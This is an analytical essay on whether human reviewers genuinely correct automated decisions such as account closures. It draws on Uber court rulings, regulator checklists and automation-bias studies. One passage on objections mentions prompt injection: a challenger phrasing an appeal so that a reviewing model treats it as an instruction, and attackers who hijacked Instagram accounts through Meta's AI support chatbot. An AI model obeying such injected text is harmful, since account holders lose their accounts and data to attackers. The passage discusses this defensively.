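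Machines can also help with the cases that people decide. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes models that summarise the evidence for a human reviewer. It also reports better decisions on ambiguous content when one model argues for the prosecution, another argues for the defence and a third judges. But if all three roles use the same underlying model, they will probably miss the same things.

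### Objections

Some laws, such as the Digital Services Act, forbid fully automated answers to challenges. A platform could still serve the purpose of these laws by letting software grant challenges but leaving refusals to people. Under that rule, software alone would have settled 47 of the 136 cases in the marketplace trial and reinstated no one whom the senior reviewer kept out. The Digital Services Act makes no exception for favourable answers, but people who get their accounts back are unlikely to complain.

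A second objection is that nobody is accountable for a machine's refusal. Bell (2026) reported in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the board had "due process concerns" about how the company handles bans. Supporters of automation can reply that software can record every check it made, so the manager responsible for it could explain the refusal. But the record is useful only if the reasons in it are sound. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% on the knowledge test, but the models' written rulings cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions. A second model that marked the rulings sometimes rated fatally flawed ones as nearly passing, which is another example of why one model should not be the only check on another. GPT-4.1 is well behind current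 models, so the rulings would probably be better today.

People can also manipulate a reviewing model, because the challenger writes part of what it reads. A dishonest courier might phrase a challenge so that the model treats it as an instruction instead of a claim to test. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*, reported that attackers had taken the accounts by misusing Meta's AI support chatbot, which could act on users' requests. Constantin later put the number of accounts affected at 34,000. Liars fool human reviewers too, but the next reviewer may catch a trick that fooled the last one, while a model may fall for the same trick thousands of times before anyone notices. The best defence is probably to make the model check claims against records that the challenger did not write, such as the location data.

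The remaining objection is that human attention may become a privilege. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* is named for the unearned ability of elites to bypass AI and get personal treatment. On social media, for example, governments and well-known users escape the crude automated moderation that applies to everyone else. Publicity can have the same effect. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but according to Constantin nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

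Supporters could reply that a published sorting rule would be fairer than the present system, in which people with contacts get help. Whether it would be fairer depends on whose losses the rule counts. If a platform refers cases to a person according to what a mistake would cost the platform, a restaurant chain that brings in £1 million a year will get a person and Nadia will get the machine. If the rule uses the challenger's loss relative to her income, Nadia goes near the front of the queue. The platform has little commercial reason to choose the second rule, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

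## How to tell a real review from a token one

A rule that sends Nadia's case to a person helps her only if that person seriously considers it. She can't easily tell whether anyone did, because a real review and a token one can end with the same email. Courts and regulators can demand more evidence than she can, and disputes involving Uber drivers show what they look for.

### Two employees in Krakow

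Uber closed four drivers' accounts for fraud and told them the decision was final. It gave three of them no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers had no chance to appeal, according to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the campaign group that took the case to court in Amsterdam.

Uber replied that people had made the decisions. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that software first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of Uber's risk team then investigated, and their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found the human involvement meaningful, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

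On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. It found too little evidence that anyone had followed the procedure, thorough as it sounded. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, notes that Uber had not shown the work of its risk team in Krakow to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained the team's qualifications or knowledge. The court saw no sign that the team had contacted the three drivers or asked for their side. It also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

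Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court accepted that a person had genuinely taken part in that decision. It did not need to find that the interview was fair or that the driver had cheated. A platform could turn interviews into a formality too, but an interview leaves better evidence of a real review than two employees agreeing on a screen, and it gives the reviewers a chance to learn facts the software didn't have.

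The ruling concerned human involvement in the original decisions, but the same questions would help expose a token review after a challenge. It also matters that Uber had to answer them, because Nadia could never prove what an employee in another country did or didn't read.

A company that can point to a human decision-maker may also escape the duty to explain the decision. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary, notes that the court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The three drivers could therefore learn which factors had counted and roughly how much, although Uber claimed trade secrecy, but the driver Uber had interviewed could not. Metikoš prefers the Austrian regulator's broader reading, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Under the Dutch court's reading, a driver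 may have to show that the human part was token before getting the explanation, and may need the explanation to show it.

The drivers won their case but did not get their information quickly. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

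### The 2026 fine

A separate case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights group, complained about Uber to the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. The Dutch Data Protection Authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty so far under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports 171 complainants and incidents between 2018 and 2022.

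Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to take needless detours or accept trips they did not intend to complete. The authority also found that the systems had suspended drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the decision as saying that Uber "also violated the right to be informed".

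Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company called the fine disproportionate and said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber denied ever automating a permanent deactivation. It also said few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many people lost income.

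If the fine survives the appeal, it will confirm that a platform in the EU can break the law by letting software suspend a worker, even temporarily, but not what a good review after a challenge looks like. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the original decisions, so the authority did not have to say how much a reviewer would have had to do.

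In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, says that a human should have reviewed the decisions "first", meaning before they took effect. The same report states that Uber failed to provide "adequate human review", which could be misread as meaning that the authority had examined Uber's reviews and found them poor. Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports Uber's point that its current policies let drivers contest suspensions, but a later review does not by itself make a prohibited decision lawful.

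A ruling of this kind would be less help to Nadia, in Leeds. British platforms may now automate most suspensions, so her case would depend on whether the later review was real, a question the Dutch fine doesn't settle.

### What regulators want to see

Regulators have tried to answer that question with lists of criteria. The ICO's draft guidance covers reviews after a challenge, and *Human review*, part of an ICO audit toolkit, adds practical detail. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, is mainly about human involvement in the original decision, but the authority considers its points relevant to later reviews too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) is a self-assessment tool for them.

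| | ICO | Dutch authority | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Power to change the result | Power to overrule the system without punishment for mistakes | Power to override the system, or halt it entirely |
| **Evidence** | All the data the system used, plus what the challenger sends | Facts the system lacked; reviewer may contact the person | Grounds for the decision, in plain language |
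| **Training** | The system's limits, risks and biases | How the system reaches results and how often it errs | Known failures and automation bias |
| **Time** | Manageable caseload | Enough for the seriousness of the decision | Maximum caseload per shift, with no other tasks |
| **Independence** | Required, but not defined | No instruction to favour the organisation's interests | Two people check high-stakes decisions separately |
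| **Record** | How the person reviewed the case, with reasons for overriding the system | How often reviewers overrule the system | All overrides, and a sample of decisions for audit |

All of them want a reviewer who can change the result and knows how the system goes wrong. They also recognise that formal authority may not be enough. The Dutch authority describes a Polish employment service whose staff could correct an algorithm's profiles of jobseekers. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check any correction and that they would have to explain it, and they rarely made one. The EDPS goes furthest and wants reviewers to be able to stop the whole system if they suspect a systemic fault. A reviewer who heard from five couriers in tower blocks in one week could halt closures for late delivery until someone had tested the app.

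The regulators differ most on evidence. The Dutch authority, like the ICO, wants reviewers to look beyond the system's data. It gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm marks as underperforming for clocking in late. A human assessor might quickly see that the worker had been at the dentist. The EDPS wants accessible appeals, but nothing on its checklist requires the reviewer to read what the person sends in, so an institution could meet every item while its reviewers looked only at the data the system had used.

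The regulators set no minimum time for a review. The Dutch authority says the right amount depends on the context, which is true, but this lets an organisation describe almost any caseload as manageable. The ICO refers to caseloads in its audit toolkit, but its draft guidance on challenges mentions time only when discussing the deadline for a reply.

The ICO also does not specify whom a reviewer should be independent of. Nadia's reviewer might work on the fraud team, under a manager who has to reduce fraud losses. The American rule for employer health plans bars the original decision-maker and that person's subordinates from reviewing the decision. A version for AI decisions could bar the people who run the software and anyone who reports to them.

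Record-keeping can unintentionally favour the machine's decision. If a reviewer has to write a paragraph to reopen an account but can uphold the closure with one click, a busy reviewer will be tempted to uphold it. The ICO's toolkit reduces this risk because it also asks organisations to log what reviewers considered when they made their final decisions. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to justify accepting the system's result as well as rejecting it.

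All these criteria would be hard for Nadia to check, because the ICO and the EDPS want organisations to report their test results to management but do not require them to tell people who challenge decisions. She can at least see whether the reply deals with the lost phone signal. If the same reply could have gone to any courier, she has reason to be suspicious. She can also request a copy of her personal data, which should include at least some of what the reviewer wrote about her.

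### Time per case

The simplest test is to compare how long reviewers spend on a case with how long it takes to read. In the best-known example, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, a doctor signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

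At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna replied that the system was not AI and dealt with common, low-cost procedures. Patients could still be left with the bill, although Cigna said that nobody went without care, because the check took place after treatment.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the patients argued that an algorithm had in effect made that decision. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

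Some states have since changed their laws. Since January 2025, California has required that a doctor or another qualified health professional, not software, make any refusal based on medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Neither law sets a minimum review time, so a doctor who opened each file for five seconds could claim to have reviewed it individually, and a regulator would need the time records to dispute that.

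The Cigna doctors were signing off on original decisions, but the test works equally well for reviews after a challenge. Suppose Nadia's file contains 1,200 words, including her message and the records of nineteen deliveries. Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so a reviewer needs about five minutes to read it, before looking at the location data. If the log shows that the reviewer opened the file at 10.02 and upheld the closure at 10.03, they cannot have read it properly.

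A short review time is less worrying when the reviewer reverses the decision, because one document can be enough to show that the system was wrong. A long review time is weak evidence of a careful review, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. The average review time can also mislead. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each of 90 files and 50 minutes on each of the other ten, the average is over five minutes, although 90 people got a token review. A better measure is the number of decisions the reviewer upheld in less time than it takes to read the file.

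If an organisation doesn't know how long its cases take, the Dutch authority suggests going through the process several times with the people who do the work, using synthetic data if necessary. If careful reviewers take twelve minutes a case and the daily quota allows only four minutes, most reviews will probably be token ones, however well the organisation has trained its staff.

### How often reviewers change the result

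The share of challenged decisions that reviewers reverse depends on how many of those decisions were wrong as well as on how good the reviewers are. If reviewers never change a decision, it may be because nobody is reading the challenges, or because the original decisions were right. The table shows four invented platforms, each with 1,000 challenges.

| Platform | Wrong decisions among those challenged | Decisions reversed | Wrong decisions left standing | Right decisions reversed |
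|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, perfect reviewers | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, reviewers who catch a tenth of errors | 400 | 40 | 360 | 0 |
| Poor system, perfect reviewers | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, reviewers who reverse 40% at random | 400 | 400 | 240 | 240 |

The reversal rate alone doesn't show whether a review is real. The first two platforms both have a rate of 4%, but the second leaves 360 people with a wrong decision. The last two both have a rate of 40%, but the reviewers on the fourth do no better than chance. A platform that wanted fewer complaints could raise its rate by reopening accounts without reading anything, and it would seem more generous than the first platform.

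The ICO and the EDPS treat frequent changes to an AI system's decisions as a possible sign that the system needs repair. This is sensible, but a platform may then want its reviewers to change fewer decisions. The Dutch authority treats the rate of changes as a starting point for further investigation.

The Dutch authority suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see what the algorithm concluded. A platform could take 200 challenged account closures and show reviewers the fraud score in a random half of them. If they reopened 30 of the 100 accounts without the score and only five of the 100 with it, the score would clearly be influencing them. They could still be right to follow it, because the score might be accurate. To find out whether reviewers notice the system's mistakes, the platform needs cases in which it already knows the right answer.

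### Planted errors

A platform can create such cases by slipping files with known mistakes into the reviewers' ordinary work. The ICO and the Dutch authority call this mystery shopping, and the EDPS calls it anomaly injection. The ICO lists it only as an option. Researchers use much the same method to test how well people correct machines.

Suppose a platform tells a regulator that its reviewers catch 80% of errors. The regulator has 20 planted, and the reviewers catch 12. They should have caught about 16, but they may have been unlucky. If each error has an 80% chance of being caught, independently of the others, the chance of catching 12 or fewer is

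P(X ≤ 12) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 12, ≈ 0.032

Here X is the number of errors caught, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 20. A team as good as the platform claims would perform this badly only about 3% of the time, so the regulator has good reason to doubt the claim. The 3% is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what else the regulator knows about the platform.

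A good score on a small test is less informative. A team that catches only 60% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 16 or more out of 20, and a 42% chance of catching at least 13, enough to avoid suspicion. Planting more errors makes the test much better at telling the teams apart.

| Errors planted | Result that raises doubt | Chance of this result if reviewers catch 80% | Chance if they catch 60% |
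|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 or fewer caught | 3% | 58% |
| 50 | 34 or fewer caught | 3% | 90% |
| 100 | 72 or fewer caught | 3% | Over 99% |

The test must also include challenged decisions that were correct. Otherwise a reviewer who reopened every account would catch all 20 errors and get a perfect score. If the platform adds 20 files in which the courier did cheat, it can measure how often reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as how often they uphold wrong ones.

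Reviewers should not be able to recognise the planted files, and no real courier should lose an account because of the test. Using invented couriers protects real ones, but the invented accounts may be easier to recognise because they may lack the untidy history of a real account. Staff who know that tests are frequent may also read more carefully. That is good for people who challenge decisions, and the EDPS recommends planted errors partly to keep reviewers alert, but the score is then valid only while testing continues. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. A platform can reduce that risk by using the results to change training and caseloads instead of punishing individuals.

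The kind of error the platform plants matters as much as the number. A misplaced decimal point is easy to spot, so catching one is little evidence of how reviewers would handle Nadia's case. A better test would be a file with nineteen late deliveries, a message about a lost phone signal, and location data on another screen that shows the courier arriving on time. A reviewer who never opens that screen will uphold the closure.

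## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

A platform can test its reviewers by planting errors. Researchers have run much the same test on thousands of people, and the results are relevant to all three views of human review. If people rarely notice a machine's mistakes, Nadia gains little from human review of her case, and the platform might do more good by spending the money on audits or on software that reviews challenges.

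### Spotting a wrong suggestion

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers, who had prepared the statements themselves, scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which came with a false statement.

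People judged about two-thirds of the AI's seven statements correctly. Accepting all seven would have scored 43%, and rejecting all seven would have scored 57%. The participants improved on the AI, but they scored only about ten points higher than if they had rejected everything.

Their success depended heavily on the kind of mistake. They caught 82% of slips such as muddled digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When recognising a mistake required applying the definitions at the bottom of the screen, they caught only 31%. Nadia's reviewer has an even harder task, because nothing in the nineteen recorded times looks wrong. The reviewer has to know, or be willing to find out, how the app records a delivery.

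Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. As a result, they rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as evidence that a preference for mental shortcuts contributes to automation bias. But the extra work also discouraged people from rejecting correct figures, and overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it.

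These two effects don't cancel out for couriers, because an honest courier whose account stays closed gains nothing when the reviewer also keeps out a cheat. This is another reason not to require a written justification for reopening an account but not for keeping it closed.

The experiment also varied whether the first three statements were all true or all false, but this made no difference to how people judged the rest. A reviewer who has just seen the fraud system make three mistakes may therefore be no more alert to a fourth.

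### Experts and thresholds

Experiments on crowdworkers may not show how professional reviewers behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that looked for automation bias. Of the ten that found it, five gave crowdworkers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three gave experts tasks like those in their real jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on suitable tasks.

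Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then estimated it again for the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real one, and it was accurate on only about half of the images. Even so, the participants' average error fell from about 14 percentage points without the AI to about 12 with it.

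The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test and a point where the number would affect a patient's treatment. A wrong AI estimate moved an expert from the right side to the wrong one in 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI (7%). A correct estimate did the reverse in 29, so following the AI across the threshold was harmful slightly more often than it was helpful.

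The 7% figure probably understates how prone the experts were to this error. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, and the error could not occur in either case. The rate must have been higher among the cases that test a reviewer, in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

An expert can make this error without trusting the AI blindly. Rosbach and colleagues model the final estimate as a weighted average:

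final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

In their data, the weight on the AI's estimate, w, was about 0.44. Suppose an expert correctly puts the tumour cells at 20% and the AI's estimate is 40%. The weighted average is 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.8%, which is over the threshold. Giving roughly equal weight to an independent adviser is usually sensible, and it probably explains why the estimates improved overall. But it can lead to the wrong decision when the outcome depends on a threshold, as it does when an account is closed for suspected fraud. A reviewer who thinks Nadia is probably honest, but shifts halfway towards a high fraud score, may uphold the closure.

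People also reject correct advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the public did. But both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, a tendency that researchers call algorithm aversion. A reviewer with this tendency would reopen the accounts of some couriers who had cheated, which would be a problem for the platform but not for Nadia.

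### Knowing something the machine does not

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) shows that people can take an active part in a decision and still make it worse. In its experiment, 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted how American pupils had done in a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other 184 could change it.

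People who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time. But they changed 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors and only 60% of those with the largest, and they made smaller corrections to the largest errors. Their predictions were 18.0 percentile points from the truth on average, compared with 17.4 for people who could not change the recommendation.

The participants had only the facts that the model had used, and those facts did not reveal which recommendations were badly wrong. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, represents a machine's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded data. It represents a person's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is relevant facts missing from the machine's data and ε is noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner. A person who has no U can predict better than the machine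 only by making better use of X, and the noise makes that less likely. In Nadia's case, U is the missing phone signal.

American bail judges have some information that the algorithm lacks, because they can read the case reports and see the defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges seemed to pay attention to details such as aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misbehavior before trial. The extra information therefore helped only the judges who could tell which details were relevant.

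In the first randomised trial of risk scores in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often they misjudged who would reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is no sign in the research that judges rely too heavily on the scores. In Virginia, risk scores influenced sentencing less over time.

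College admissions staff have also shown some independence from algorithmic scores. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally good at predicting admission but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, staff saw the score from one model, chosen at random. When the scores differed, applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted if staff saw the higher one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

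The margin of error allows for an effect of up to about one percentage point, which would be substantial when only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The study also can't show whether the staff recognised bad scores or gave all the scores little weight. They had other information, including letters of recommendation that the models weren't given.

Lee and colleagues summarise some earlier evidence that staff can recognise a bad score. Workers on an American child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But people can also use their discretion unfairly. When Kentucky introduced recommended bail conditions based on risk scores, judges overrode them to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

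### Staff who rarely disagree

Polish job-centre staff corrected their software's profiles of jobseekers in just under one case in 100, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most of them lacked the time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble from supervisors.

Staff cannot have corrected more errors than the number of decisions they overrode. If the software put one person in ten in the wrong profile, an override rate of 1% would leave at least nine in ten of those errors uncorrected. Nobody knows the error rate, but a rate below 1% would be surprising. HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, notes that the questionnaire asked people for their main obstacle to finding work and accepted only 22 possible answers.

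In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the system 96.8% of the time. Many of its assessments may be right, but the paper suggests that the design of the screen contributes to the agreement. Staff see the system's assessment and press a button to confirm or modify it, so they never have to form their own view. Neither would a reviewer who was shown a closure for fraud and asked to confirm or modify it.

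The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some decided without AI, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

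Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Yet participants followed neither system closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but the AI's bias still affected the participants' choices.

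EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". This strongly supports checking whole systems, because removing gender from the model changed the outcome and putting a professional in charge of it did not. It is weaker evidence about individual review, because participants saw one pair of applicants at a time and discrimination is much easier to see across many decisions than in one.

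### Why a challenge may be different

All of these studies concern people who made decisions with a machine's advice. None tests a reviewer who reconsiders a decision after the affected person has objected to it. There are reasons to expect such a reviewer to do either better or worse.

A challenge helps mainly by supplying information missing from the data. Sele and Chugunova's participants would probably have corrected more of the large errors if the pupils had been able to write in and explain what the nine facts about them left out. Senior reviewers at the online marketplace often reversed a rejection after making extra checks, which offers some indirect support.

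Another advantage is that people are more likely to challenge a decision when it is wrong. Suppose reviewers correct a share c of wrong decisions and spoil a share s of right ones, and that a share e of the decisions they see are wrong. They remove more errors than they add only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s, or equivalently e > s / (c + s)

The threshold is about 9% for the careful reviewer in the earlier cost calculation, who corrects half of the wrong closures and reopens 5% of the accounts that the platform was right to close.

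| Wrong closures, per 1,000 reviewed | Corrected | Right closures reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 400 | 200 | 30 | 230 |

If this person checked every closure before it took effect, and 2% were wrong, the number of wrong decisions would almost triple. If they reviewed only challenged closures, and 20% of those were wrong, the number would fall by 30%. So an experiment in which people make a fairly accurate system worse does not show that they would do harm when reviewing challenges to it. This calculation counts every mistake equally, but wrongly closing an account usually does more harm than wrongly reopening one.

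However, the reviewer of a challenge knows that the account is already closed and that a colleague may have to explain why. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests first when those conflicted with fairness. A reviewer with that attitude could read Nadia's message about the phone signal carefully and still look for a reason to reject it.

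The reviewer also has to decide whether to believe the courier. Nobody in these experiments tried to deceive the participants, but a courier who cheated can also blame the phone. A reviewer who has read the same excuse from fifty couriers may stop checking whether it is true, which could cancel much of the benefit of new evidence.

### How much time a good review needs

The experimental evidence is unclear. In Beck and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the statements they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. After the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences between people, those who took longer over the task caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

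Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong AI estimates led the experts across the 25% line 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases, this difference may be due to chance. The experts also gave the AI more weight under the countdown, 0.48 instead of 0.41. A countdown on a single image doesn't closely reproduce the conditions of working through a long queue of cases.

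Patent offices provide better evidence on the effect of giving officials less time for real decisions. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed American patent examiners as they were promoted. Examiners get less time per application after each promotion because the patent office expects senior examiners to work faster. The office also assigns applications largely at random within each technical unit, so promoted examiners do not simply get easier cases (Frakes and Wasserman, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, 2019). The data covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

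Patent examiners get about half as much time per application at a senior grade as at a junior one. Frakes and Wasserman found that this reduction raised examiners' grant rates by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points, after allowing for experience. Examiners also scrutinised applications less as their time fell, and the extra patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that examiners were making more mistakes and not just becoming less strict. If every examiner had as much time as a junior one, the patent office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points.

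Less time leads to more grants because the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner has to find and write down grounds to refuse one, but can grant it when time runs out. When a courier challenges the closure of an account, the account usually stays closed unless the reviewer finds a reason to reopen it, so a hurried reviewer will tend to uphold the closure. A platform could reverse this by reopening the account unless the reviewer records specific evidence of fraud. Shortage of time would then favour couriers, including some who had cheated.

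This reasoning applies to AI decisions better than the numbers do. According to Frakes and Wasserman, an American patent examiner spends about 18 hours on an application, much of it searching for earlier inventions, and that search can always go on longer. A review of Nadia's file can be finished. If a careful review takes twelve minutes, halving the time leaves enough to read the file but probably not to compare nineteen deliveries with the location data. Doubling it would add little, because after twelve minutes the reviewer has already seen whether she was at the right addresses. In a case like hers, the reviewer most needs enough time for the check that could prove her right.

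### Changes that might make reviewers better

Paying people for accuracy had no meaningful effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The bonus was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate tenth of participants, so many may have thought they had no chance of getting it. Participants may also have been doing their best already, and a bonus cannot help someone who does not understand the rule that the machine has broken.

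Choosing different reviewers looks more promising. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants a week before the task. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. In the pathology study, more experienced staff relied less on the AI. These findings could be a reason for a platform not to staff its review team with new recruits or people who admire its fraud system. But neither study assigned attitudes or experience at random, so training reviewers to be sceptical might not produce the same result. The cadets' training also does not seem to have made them more willing to accept correct advice.

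Bengio and colleagues list other proposals, such as making people more accountable for their decisions and running "reliance drills" that test whether staff depend too much on an AI. They warn that the usefulness of these ideas, some of which come from work on older kinds of automation, depends heavily on the task and the people involved. Accountability can backfire. The Polish clerks left the software's mistakes alone partly because they were accountable to their supervisors.

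Reviewers could also judge the case before they see the machine's answer, which would address the problem with the two buttons in Catalonia. There is some evidence that slow, deliberate thinking makes people less likely to settle on the first suggestion they see. But some of the pathologists and some of the people in the West Point study gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, even though they had all answered on their own before they saw the AI's answer.

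This remedy is also harder to apply to a challenge. The platform can hide the fraud score and the system's reasons from the reviewer, but not the outcome, because the courier is challenging the closure of the account. It could instead make the reviewer answer a factual question first, such as where the courier's phone was at each of the nineteen recorded times. The reviewer would then have to open the location data before seeing a score that might make this seem unnecessary.

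How much time reviewers would need to add depends on what the platform does now. Suppose a reviewer has 100 challenges, of which 80 look easy. If the reviewer sees the score first and spends two minutes on each easy case and twelve on each of the others, the work takes under seven hours. If the reviewer has to examine every file before seeing the score, at twelve minutes each, it takes 20. The extra 13 hours would be spent on the 80 files that look easy. Nadia's would be among them because of its high fraud score and nineteen late deliveries, which is a reason not to treat the extra time as waste.

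## What reversal rates show

Researchers know the right answers, so they can count the errors that reviewers catch. Platforms and insurers usually don't, so they publish how often they changed a decision after someone challenged it. These reversal rates range from about 3% to over 90%, but they don't directly measure how often decisions are wrong.

### Complaints to platforms in the EU

Since the Digital Services Act began to apply, users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law, so most of these disputes were probably about a company's rules.

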